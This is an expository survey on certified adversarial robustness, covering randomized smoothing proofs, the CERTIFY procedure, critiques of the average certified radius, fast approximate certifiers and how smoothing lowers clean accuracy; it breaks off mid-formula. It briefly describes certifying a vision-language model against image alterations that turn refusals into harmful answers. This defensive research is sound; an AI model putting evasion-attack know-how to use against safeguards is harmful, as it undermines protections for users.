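# Trade-offs between certified robustness and clean accuracy in ensemble and smoothed classifiers

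## What is certified and how the cost in accuracy is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "lorry" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and good ones classify most new inputs correctly. However, an attacker can often find a small change to an input that makes the classifier assign it to a different class. In a photograph, this change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example, and its use against a trained model an evasion attack.

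A certificate is a proof that a classifier's predicted label stays the same for every alteration of an input within a stated limit. Certified classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test inputs that they label correctly. Of the two families covered here, smoothed classifiers add random noise to many copies of an input and return the label that an ordinary model, the base classifier, gives most often. Ensembles combine several models, called members, by voting or averaging. The measured loss of accuracy in either family depends a good deal on what one counts.

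### The size of an alteration

A classifier's input is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or packet counts. An alteration adds some amount to each number, and a norm measures the alteration's overall size. The L0 norm counts the numbers that changed. The L1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring sign. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change, again ignoring sign. For example, an alteration that changes only two numbers, adding 3 to one and subtracting 4 from the other, has size 2 in L0, 7 in L1, 5 in L2 and 4 in L-infinity. The attacker's limit is the largest size, in a chosen norm, that an alteration may have.

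A certified figure means little without its norm and its limit. With two features, the region within the limit is a diamond under L1, a circle under L2 and a square under L-infinity, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) illustrate in *SoK*, their survey of the field. With d features, the corners of the L-infinity region are √d times further from the centre than its sides are, so an L2 certificate has to reach √d times the L-infinity limit to cover an L-infinity attacker. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, calculates this distance for detectors of malicious network traffic. An attacker who may shift each feature by 0.05 can move an input by an L2 distance of up to 0.19 with 14 features and 0.26 with 27, while the smallest L2 radius in Li's results is 0.05. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that such mismatches lead to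 unfounded confidence.

### Stability, robustness and kinds of guarantee

In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) distinguish stability from robustness, two properties that people conflate when they use "robustness" loosely. A classifier is stable on an input if no alteration within the attacker's limit changes the predicted label. It is robust on that input if it is stable and the label is correct.

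A certificate concerns only whether the label changes, so a classifier can be certified on every input and still be inaccurate. A spam filter that lets every message through is perfectly stable but catches no spam. Cullen and colleagues describe a smoothed classifier that gives one fixed label with probability 0.75 everywhere, so it certifies every input but has low accuracy. They also point out that an input an attacker has already altered can carry a valid certificate for the wrong label. Researchers can discard such cases on a test set because they know the true labels, but a company running the classifier on live inputs can't.

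For large models, it is usually infeasible to compute the exact distance from a correctly labelled input to the nearest input that the model labels differently, so researchers bound it from above and below. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.8 proves that the distance is at most 0.8, and a certificate of radius 0.5 proves that it is at least 0.5. The certified radius is a lower bound, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) stress in *MACER*. A small radius may therefore mean that the classifier is fragile or only that the proof is loose.

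Empirical robustness is the share of inputs that withstand the attacks tried, so it tends to overestimate true robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked robust on this measure.

A deterministic certificate holds with certainty, while a probabilistic one has a small stated probability of being wrong because it relies on random sampling. Cohen and colleagues set that probability at 0.1% per input, so we should expect at most about one false certificate among a thousand certified inputs.

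Certification methods differ in what their stated probability covers. For Cohen and colleagues, it covers only the random noise drawn for the input being certified. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of that sampling with a second network that predicts the outcome, and calibrates the predictions on held-out data. Its probability therefore also covers the chance involved in which inputs are drawn, and the guarantee fails if live inputs stop resembling the calibration data. The main comparison in *RRISE* allows every method a 25% chance of failure. This is fair among those methods, but the resulting accuracies are not comparable with figures that hold with 99.9% confidence.

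### Ensembles and trees

The simplest way to combine models is hard voting, in which each member predicts a label and the most common one is chosen. The alternative is to average the members' scores and choose the label with the highest average. The two methods can give different results. If three members assign malware probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, hard voting gives "harmless" by two to one, while averaging gives 0.57 and the label "malware".

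Many ensembles in security work consist of decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of threshold questions (is the packet count above 12?) that ends in a leaf, which holds a label or a score. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes a tree as a partition of the input space with one value for each part. A single tree is therefore easy to certify deterministically, by finding every leaf that the input could reach within the attacker's limit and checking that they all hold the same label. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and features, then combines their outputs by voting or averaging. Boosting trains trees one after another, fitting each to the earlier trees' errors, and adds up their scores. Both kinds of ensemble are much harder to certify than a single tree, because an alteration that fools one tree may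 not affect another.

### Four measures and a small example

The natural way to measure the accuracy lost to certification is to subtract the certified model's clean accuracy from an ordinary model's. On one of Li's traffic datasets, the ordinary model reaches about 84%, and the smoothed classifiers reach 74% to 82% depending on the noise.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and certifies against alterations of size up to r. Zhai and colleagues note that an input can fail this test because its predicted label is wrong, or because the label is right but the certified radius is too small. The curve of certified accuracy against r never rises as r increases.

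The average certified radius summarizes that curve as a single number, the area under it. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting the radius as zero for every input the classifier gets wrong.

Abstention complicates all three. A smoothed classifier abstains when the vote among noisy copies is too close to call. How often it abstains depends partly on the number of copies. In one experiment on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, Cohen and colleagues saw abstention fall from 12% of inputs with 100 copies to 1% with 10,000. Most authors count an abstention as a failure in certified accuracy, which is the safe convention because otherwise a classifier could raise its score by abstaining on hard inputs. Conventions for clean accuracy vary more. Li's "smooth accuracy" scores the classifier on its most frequent label even where it abstains, so the figures of 74% to 82%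 above are somewhat generous.

An invented example with five test inputs shows how much the measures can differ. Each cell in the upper rows gives the outcome and the certified radius. An abstention counts as a failure throughout.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | correct, 0.6 | correct, 2.0 |
| Input 2 | correct, 0.6 | correct, 1.5 |
| Input 3 | correct, 0.5 | correct, 0.1 |
| Input 4 | correct, 0.3 | wrong, 0.9 |
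| Input 5 | abstains | wrong, 0.7 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 80% | 60% |
| **Certified stable at 0.5, right or wrong** | 60% | 80% |
| **Certified accuracy at 0.5** | 60% | 40% |
| **Certified accuracy at 1.0** | 0% | 40% |
| **Average certified radius** | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Model A has higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Model B has higher certified accuracy at radius 1.0, and its average certified radius is nearly twice as large, though almost all of that average comes from two easy inputs. B also scores higher on stability when correctness is ignored, because that measure counts two inputs it confidently misclassifies. Which model is preferable depends on how large an alteration the attacker can make, which the average radius does not show.

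### The case against the average certified radius

In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) surveyed papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these papers customised their models and claimed the best results to date. Eight of the ten reported the average certified radius, and seven of those eight based their claim on it without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

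Cohen and colleagues proved that a smoothed classifier's certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where σ is the noise level, p_A is the probability that the base classifier gives its most frequent label under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The radius grows without bound as p_A approaches 1. In practice p_A isn't known exactly, so the certifier estimates a conservative lower bound from N noisy copies of the input, which limits the radius even when all N copies get the same label.

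Now take the classifier that always gives the same label. Its p_A is exactly 1, so on every input that happens to belong to its favourite class it earns the largest radius that N copies allow. With enough copies, its average certified radius exceeds any number one cares to name. Sun and colleagues compare it, on two equally common classes with σ = 1, with a classifier that is right on every input with p_A = 0.9:

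| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Correct everywhere, p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice as the sampling budget grows, and the constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. This result is damaging for the measure because the constant classifier is useless, while the other classifier is never wrong.

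The problem with the average certified radius is that Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Inputs with p_A below one half contribute nothing, so a researcher trying to raise the average has a strong incentive to give up on them.

Sun and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving up on hard inputs. They trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, discarded the training images that the model found hard, and pushed p_A as high as possible on the rest. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius rose to 0.760, against 0.562 for plain training on noisy images and 0.757 for the best earlier method. Clean accuracy fell from 68.7% under plain training to 59.3%. Certified accuracy fell from 57.6% to 54.8% at radius 0.25 but rose from 23.7% to 38.9% at radius 1.0, which is a useful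 gain against an attacker with a limit of 1.0. Sun and colleagues grant that the field has made progress, but they object that a reader who sees only the average radius would conclude that the new model is a third better and miss the loss of nine points in clean accuracy.

They propose two replacements. When everyone certifies with the same number of copies and the same confidence, researchers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the noise level separately for each. When these settings differ, researchers should publish the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with many copies. Anyone can then work out certified accuracy for other settings without running the model again. In their worked case, certifying radius 0.5 with 100 copies at 99% confidence and σ = 1 requires p_A of at least 0.81. Their model reaches this on 31.6% of inputs, which is therefore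 its expected certified accuracy. One model then counts as better only if it has the larger share of inputs above every threshold from 0.5 to 1. This will leave many pairs of models unranked, which seems right for models A and B above.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still analyses the average certified radius alongside certified accuracy. Li reports certified accuracy at several radii and a median radius that excludes inputs on which the classifier abstained.

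### One method's trade-off and a limit on all methods

Cohen and colleagues describe σ as the setting that controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Their ImageNet results show what turning it does:

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers clean accuracy. This trade-off is not always smooth. On one of Li's datasets, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 rose from 76% to 79% and then fell to 67% as σ increased from 0.25 to 0.50 to 1.00.

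Figures like these describe one method trained in one way. A better base classifier or a tighter proof could raise both clean and certified accuracy at every point on the curve, so the curve's slope is not evidence that robustness must reduce accuracy. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that there may be no fundamental trade-off between accuracy, robustness and certifiability.

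Proving a limit on all methods requires an argument about the data that holds for any classifier. If two inputs with different correct labels are closer together than twice the attacker's maximum perturbation, the attacker can reach the midpoint from either input. No classifier can give the midpoint both labels, so at least one of the two inputs must lack robustness. How often real data contain such pairs is an empirical question that tuning σ cannot answer.

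## How randomised smoothing turns noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing can certify any base classifier, because the proof depends only on how often that classifier gives each label under noise. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each number in the input x. If an attacker shifts x by much less than σ, the new distribution of noisy inputs mostly overlaps the old one, so the label frequencies can't change much.

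The noise is far larger than the alterations it guards against. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it an L2 distance of about 28, while the radii certified with that noise are below 2. But in any single direction, including the direction of the attack, the noise typically moves the image by only about 0.5, and the proof depends on this smaller distance.

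### The theorem

As before, p_A is the probability of the base classifier's most frequent label under noise. Call that label A, and let p_B be the probability of the second most frequent one. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives label A to every altered input whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which makes the radius smaller.

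The probabilities of all labels add up to 1, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Substituting this bound and using the symmetry of the bell curve gives the shorter form used above, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The short form can give a smaller radius than the full formula. If p_A is 0.7 and the runner-up has only 0.1, the full formula gives 0.90σ and the short one 0.52σ. Cohen and colleagues use the short form anyway, because they found that the noisy copies not classified as A are usually assigned to a single runner-up.

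### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose there are only two labels, and let δ be the attacker's change to x. The only known fact about the base classifier is that it returns A with probability p_A when noise is added to x. The proof requires the lowest probability of A consistent with this fact when the same noise is added to x + δ.

A base classifier built to make that share as small as possible would give A at points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio of the shifted density to the original one depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily with that distance. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and the other label beyond it. Each side of such a boundary is a half-space. (Statisticians will recognise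 the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart.)

If A covers a share p_A of the original cloud, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the cloud's centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, the L2 length of δ, reduces A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). That share stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary, so label A is safe whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 away. An alteration of size 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the vote, and one of size 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

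Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. For any alteration longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly those probabilities whose smoothed version changes its label. Two earlier proofs for the same kind of noise gave smaller radii.

A particular smoothed classifier may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct an example with a single feature, in which the base classifier gives label 1 everywhere except in an interval around zero. The interval contains slightly less than half of the noise around the input 0, and even less of the noise around any other input. The smoothed classifier therefore gives label 1 everywhere and no attack can succeed, but the certified radius at 0 can be made arbitrarily close to zero. If the base classifier instead separates two labels with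 a flat boundary, the certified radius is exactly the distance to that boundary.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies with noise and then answers queries with the base classifier has no guarantee. The proof also assumes that the noise has the same σ around the original and perturbed inputs, so methods that vary the noise from input to input need a further argument.

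### The CERTIFY procedure

For a neural network, no one can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a procedure they call CERTIFY:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies of the input (100 in their experiments) and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set of noisy copies (100,000) and count how many receive the candidate label.
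3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, which they set at 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the candidate label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be fresh because when a label is picked for its high count in one sample, its frequency in that sample tends to overstate its probability. If the candidate is wrong, the procedure usually abstains, because the lower bound on the candidate's probability is unlikely to exceed one half.

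The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool for estimating proportions. It is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability α. The calculation is exact for any number of copies, but a small sample puts the bound much further below the observed proportion. If σ = 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, 100 copies give a lower bound of about 0.775 and a radius of 0.38, while 100,000 copies give 0.897 and 0.63.

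Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies per ImageNet image, it took 0.15 seconds and was right on 65% of images, against 69% with 10,000 copies. The guarantee applies to the label that would win over unlimited noisy copies, but a real system uses only a sample. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore stay just inside the certified radius and bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system abstains much of the time. Except with the small stated probability, this attack can't make the system return a wrong label, but for some systems abstaining is itself harmful.

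### What more noise buys and costs

Reversing the formula gives the p_A that an input needs for a given radius r, which is Φ(r/σ):

| Noise level σ | p_A needed for radius 0.5 | p_A needed for radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.977 | 0.99997 |
| 0.50 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
| 1.00 | 0.691 | 0.841 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers the share of noisy copies that the base classifier must assign to the top class, for a certified radius of 0.5, from nearly all to a little over two-thirds. But the classifier then has to recognise images under four times as much noise, which hides detail and can shrink the region that a class occupies. More noise helps only if p_A, the probability that the classifier picks the top class under noise, falls more slowly than the required share.

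An ordinary network does badly here, since it has never seen images this noisy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each base classifier on images with the same noise that they would use for certification. Their results on CIFAR-10, from 2019, were these:

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
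| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The clean accuracy lost for each point of certified accuracy gained varies widely. At radius 0.5, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 gains one point of certified accuracy and loses 11 points of clean accuracy. At radius 1.0, doubling σ again to 1.00 gains no certified accuracy and loses another 19 points of clean accuracy. The extra noise is worth adding only against an attacker whose perturbation limit is well above 1.0.

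The ImageNet results given earlier follow a similar pattern. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 49% with σ = 0.25, 46% with σ = 0.50 and 38% with σ = 1.00. At radius 1.0, it was 37% with σ = 0.50 and 33% with σ = 1.00. At radius 2.0, only σ = 1.00 certified any images, reaching 19%. These percentages come from 500 test images, so each could be off by about four points. Later training methods improved on this baseline.

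### The ceiling set by sampling

The zeros in the CIFAR-10 table don't show that the classifiers were fragile at those radii. They come from the number of samples. Suppose that every one of n noisy copies receives the same label. The true p_A could still be slightly below 1, and the best lower bound is α^(1/n), the value at which n agreements in a row would have probability α. The radius therefore can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), however robust the classifier is. With α = 0.001, the ceiling rises slowly:

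| Noisy copies | Highest possible lower bound on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

With 100,000 copies, σ = 0.25 can't certify anything beyond a radius of 0.95, which is why that row of the CIFAR-10 table shows zero at 1.0. A million copies would raise the ceiling only to about 4.3σ. Partly because of this statistical ceiling, which doesn't depend on the images, defending against an attacker with a large limit requires a larger σ, which tends to lower clean accuracy.

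### How much is lost with fewer samples

The compute needed for sampling matters more as base classifiers grow. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* gives a general estimate of how much a smaller sample weakens the guarantee. The estimate starts from an approximation to the Clopper–Pearson bound, in which the lower bound with n copies falls short of p_A by about z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), where z depends on the confidence and is about 3.3 for α = 0.001.

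An input loses its certificate at a given radius when the required probability lies between the lower bound and p_A. The gap between these two is at most z/(2√n), because √(p_A(1 − p_A)) is at most one half. If the required probability is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1, a given input loses its certificate for at most a fraction z/√n of those values, so the average loss of certified accuracy is at most about z/√n. By the same approximation, the average certified radius is about 1 − 1.64z/√n times its value with unlimited samples, assuming that p_A is above 0.7 on nearly all inputs.

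With 100 copies, the formulas predict an average loss of at most 33 points of certified accuracy and a radius that is 46% of the ideal. With 10,000 copies, the maximum average loss falls to 3 points and the predicted radius rises to 95% of the ideal.

The experiment used LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers written questions about images. The researchers gave it harmful requests together with noisy copies of an image, and a second model judged whether each answer was harmful. Here, a certificate means that no small change to the image can turn a majority of refusals into a majority of harmful answers. The average certified radius with 100 copies was about half the radius with 10,000, as predicted. Certified accuracy was only about 15% lower, roughly half the worst-case drop under the formula. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000.

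This trade-off suits a defender who cares about small alterations. But the estimate is an average over radii, and certified accuracy at a particular radius can fall to zero. With σ = 0.5 and 100 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.75, so the 22% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 would drop to zero.

### Replacing the samples with a formula

Two methods from 2026 remove nearly all of the noisy runs. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) use one run of the network on the unaltered input to calculate the effect of noise. They treat all layers but the last as linear near that input, so Gaussian noise in the input produces approximately Gaussian class scores. They also allow for some uncertainty in the weights of the last layer. A formula called the Laplace bridge then converts the Gaussian scores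 into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Drawing 100,000 samples from it takes little compute because the network doesn't have to run again. The method counts how often the top label has the largest probability, applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to that count and uses the result as p_A in σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The reported numbers are striking, all the more so because the base classifiers had no training on noise. The standard method's figures here are for base classifiers that did, and σ is 0.5 throughout:

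| | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | Time per image | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 63.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 s | 56.5% | 34.6% | 123.5 s |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 85.4% | 75.2% | 0.7 s | 67.0% | 46.5% | 10.8 s |

On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

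The guarantee doesn't carry over, because the Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the base classifier's real behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the conversion from Gaussian to Dirichlet is accurate when the class scores vary little, but their bound contains an unknown constant and is not used to calculate the radius. No bound covers the linear approximation, which is reliable only for small noise, and σ = 0.5 is not small for a network trained without noise.

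Their own comparison suggests that the error is very large. When they applied standard sampling to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without noise, it certified the correct label on only 8.4% of images at radius 0. With 100,000 copies, sampling would almost always confirm a true p_A above 0.51. Yet they report certificates at radius 1.0 for 75.2% of images with the new method, which would require p_A to be at least 0.977 on all of them. Both results can't be true of the same smoothed classifier, and only direct sampling has a proof behind it, so the 85.4% and 75.2% figures should not count as certified accuracy under the theorem.

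### Measuring the error of a prediction

RRISE, a method by Park and colleagues, also relies on an approximation, but it measures the error and subtracts it. Before deployment, they run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record the share of copies assigned to each label. They then retrain the last layer of a copy of the base classifier to predict these shares from the clean image.

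Conformal calibration then uses errors on held-out inputs to bound the error on a new one. For each held-out input, the researchers compare the predicted probability of the top label with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from real sampling. They choose an offset at least as large as the overprediction on nearly all of these inputs. For a new input, the method subtracts the offset from the predicted probability and computes the radius as usual. If the adjusted probability is above one half, the predicted label also matches the smoothed classifier's label, again with the stated probability.

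The offset greatly reduces the radius that can be certified at strict confidence levels. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.02 when the allowed failure rate is 25%, as in the main comparison, and 0.40 when the rate is 1%. At 1%, even a predicted probability of 1 falls to 0.60 once the offset is subtracted, so with σ = 0.25 no radius can exceed 0.06. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the offset at 1% is 0.76 and nothing can be certified.

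Park and colleagues report that certified accuracy at radius 0 stays within 0.84 points of standard sampling on four datasets, for example 70.3% against 70.9% on CIFAR-10. However, they report 33.91% on CIFAR-100 at every failure rate, including 1%, where no input can have a certificate. They seem to have counted correct labels without applying the offset, so the close match with sampling is weaker evidence than it looks.

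The saving in computation is clearer. After about 500 million initial runs of the network on CIFAR-10, each new certificate takes one run instead of 10,000. The method uses less total computation than standard sampling once it has issued about 50,000 certificates. It takes about 200,000 certificates to use less than methods that stop sampling early on easy inputs.

A more basic weakness is that the certificate guarantees a constant label around x only for the smoothed classifier, while the deployed system returns the second network's label. Calibration shows that the two labels usually agree on inputs drawn like the held-out ones, but an attacker's inputs are not drawn that way. The proof does not rule out that an alteration inside the certified radius could change the second network's label. Running the smoothed classifier itself on suspicious inputs would fix this, but it would require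 the sampling that RRISE was meant to avoid.

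## Why smoothing lowers clean accuracy and what training recovers

Smoothing lowers clean accuracy in three ways. The base classifier has to label noisy copies of the input, and noise hides some of the detail it needs. The vote over those copies moves the boundaries between classes, so smoothing can introduce mistakes even when the base classifier is perfect. The certification procedure also abstains when the vote is too close, which counts as a failure even if the leading label is right.

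The noise can severely reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained only on clean images, as the CIFAR-10 results above showed. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues found that such a classifier certified the correct label on only 0.4% of images, even at radius 0.

Figures from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, help separate the effects of noise and voting. Their classifier correctly labels 97.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy falls to about 85% on single copies with noise of σ = 0.25 that a denoiser has partly cleaned up. Voting over 100,000 such copies gives 88%, counting abstentions as failures. At σ = 0.5, accuracy is about 72% on single copies and 77% with voting. Voting therefore recovers a few of the percentage points lost to noise, because the correct class wins almost every time when the classifier recognises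 an image in 70% of its copies. This gain masks any accuracy lost to the shifted boundaries and abstentions.

Some abstentions are avoidable. Suppose the correct label gets 40% of the noisy copies and the runner-up gets 25%. The smoothed classifier is right, but the standard procedure abstains because no label has a majority. The full radius formula, which uses the runner-up's share, would certify a radius of 0.21σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a way to estimate the shares of several classes with valid confidence intervals and without retraining, and reports higher certified accuracy as a result.

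### How averaging shrinks a class

Take an input with a single feature. Class A occupies the band from −0.5 to 0.5, class B occupies everything outside it, and the base classifier is always right. After smoothing, a point at distance t from the centre of the band gets label A with probability

Φ((0.5 − t)/σ) − Φ((−0.5 − t)/σ),

which is the share of the noise around that point that lands inside the band. At the edge of the band with σ = 0.5, this is 0.500 − 0.023 = 0.477. Half of the noise falls outside on the near side, and a little more jumps right across the band and out of the far side. Label A loses the vote there, so the boundary moves inwards.

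| Noise level σ | Half-width of A after smoothing | A's share of the vote at the centre | Certified radius at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 68% | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | none | below 50% | none |

The smoothed classifier never predicts class A once σ exceeds about 0.74. If A's inputs are spread evenly over the band, smoothing misclassifies about 7% of them at σ = 0.5 and more than half at σ = 0.7, but it misclassifies no class B inputs. The certified radius at the centre of the band also shrinks as σ grows, so extra noise reduces both accuracy and robustness for a compact class like this one.

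Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this happens to every bounded decision region (the set of inputs that a classifier gives a certain label) when σ is large enough. With d features and c classes, a region that fits inside a ball of radius R vanishes once σ exceeds R√(c/d). More features make this worse because noise with the same σ moves a point further. With two classes, a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.65 if there are 3 features and at σ = 0.14 if there are 50. By the formula, a ball of radius 10 in a two-class problem with CIFAR-10's 3,072 features would vanish by σ = 0.26.

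Real decision regions can be unbounded. Mohapatra and colleagues show that if a class's region lay entirely within the range of valid pixel values, nothing in it could be certified for σ above 0.71. The networks of Cohen and colleagues still certified 47% of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.00, so at least some of their regions must extend well outside that range. Mohapatra and colleagues also proved that when a region is shaped like a cone extending to infinity, smoothing moves its tip inward in proportion to σ but never eliminates the region. Smoothing does not move a flat boundary between two classes.

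### The gap between classes

Smoothing lowers accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and measured the accuracy of each class after smoothing. At σ = 0.12, the worst class averaged 68% and the best 93%. At σ = 1.00, they averaged 21% and 73%, so the gap roughly doubled. Cats were the worst class at both noise levels. When a network was trained without noise, at least three-quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5 and one had 98%, which means that the network gave nearly every noisy image the same label.

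The experiments do not show how much of this gap comes from shrinking regions. The theorems show that averaging alone can produce such a gap, but the ordinary network's accuracy already ranged from 78% to 96% across classes, and noise also makes images harder to classify by hiding the fine detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

### Why noise training may not repair it

The obvious remedy is to train the base classifier on noisy copies of the inputs, but in the band example this can go wrong in either direction. Suppose first that the inputs of both classes are equally dense along the line. A noisy point is then more likely to have come from A only if more than half of a noise cloud centred on it lies inside the band. A base classifier that learns this perfectly at σ = 0.5 gives A a half-width of 0.47, and the vote then shrinks it again, to 0.42.

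If A's inputs are instead twice as dense as B's, the best guess for a noisy point is A out to a distance of 0.70. The vote barely changes that, so A takes over much of B's region. Mohapatra and colleagues describe the same tension in general terms. Noise training enlarges compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinking, but with a lot of noise a compact class can dominate its neighbours.

They also tried using more noisy copies of each training image. At σ = 0.5, going from 1 copy to 10 raised accuracy on the worst class from 46% to 51% and left the best class at 84%. With 50 copies, accuracy on the worst class fell to zero. They take this as a sign of a deeper problem with noise training, though an accuracy of exactly zero could also mean the training run failed.

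Another problem is that noise training minimises the average loss over noisy copies, whereas the smoothed classifier's performance depends on the loss of the averaged prediction. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the average loss is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction, so reducing it helps, but only indirectly. Training penalises every noisy copy that the network gets wrong, even though the smoothed classifier needs only a majority of them to be right.

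### Training for the vote

Several methods therefore train the base classifier to perform well once smoothed. The comparisons below use published figures that Carlini and colleagues collected, taking the best of three noise levels at each radius. The baseline, plain noise training, certifies 61% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, with 75% clean accuracy, and 22% at radius 1.0, with 66% clean accuracy.

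SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a form of adversarial training. For each training image, it searches for the small alteration that most reduces the smoothed classifier's confidence in the correct label, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered image. Certified accuracy rises to 67% at radius 0.25 with clean accuracy unchanged. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy rises to 38%, but clean accuracy falls to 57%. Additional training images help more at small radii, raising certified accuracy to 75% at radius 0.25 and 40% at radius 1.0.

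Consistency training adds a penalty when noisy copies of the same image get different predictions. If f(x + δ) is the list of class probabilities for one noisy copy and f̂(x) is their average over the noise, the penalty is

λ · E[KL(f̂(x) ‖ f(x + δ))] + η · H(f̂(x)).

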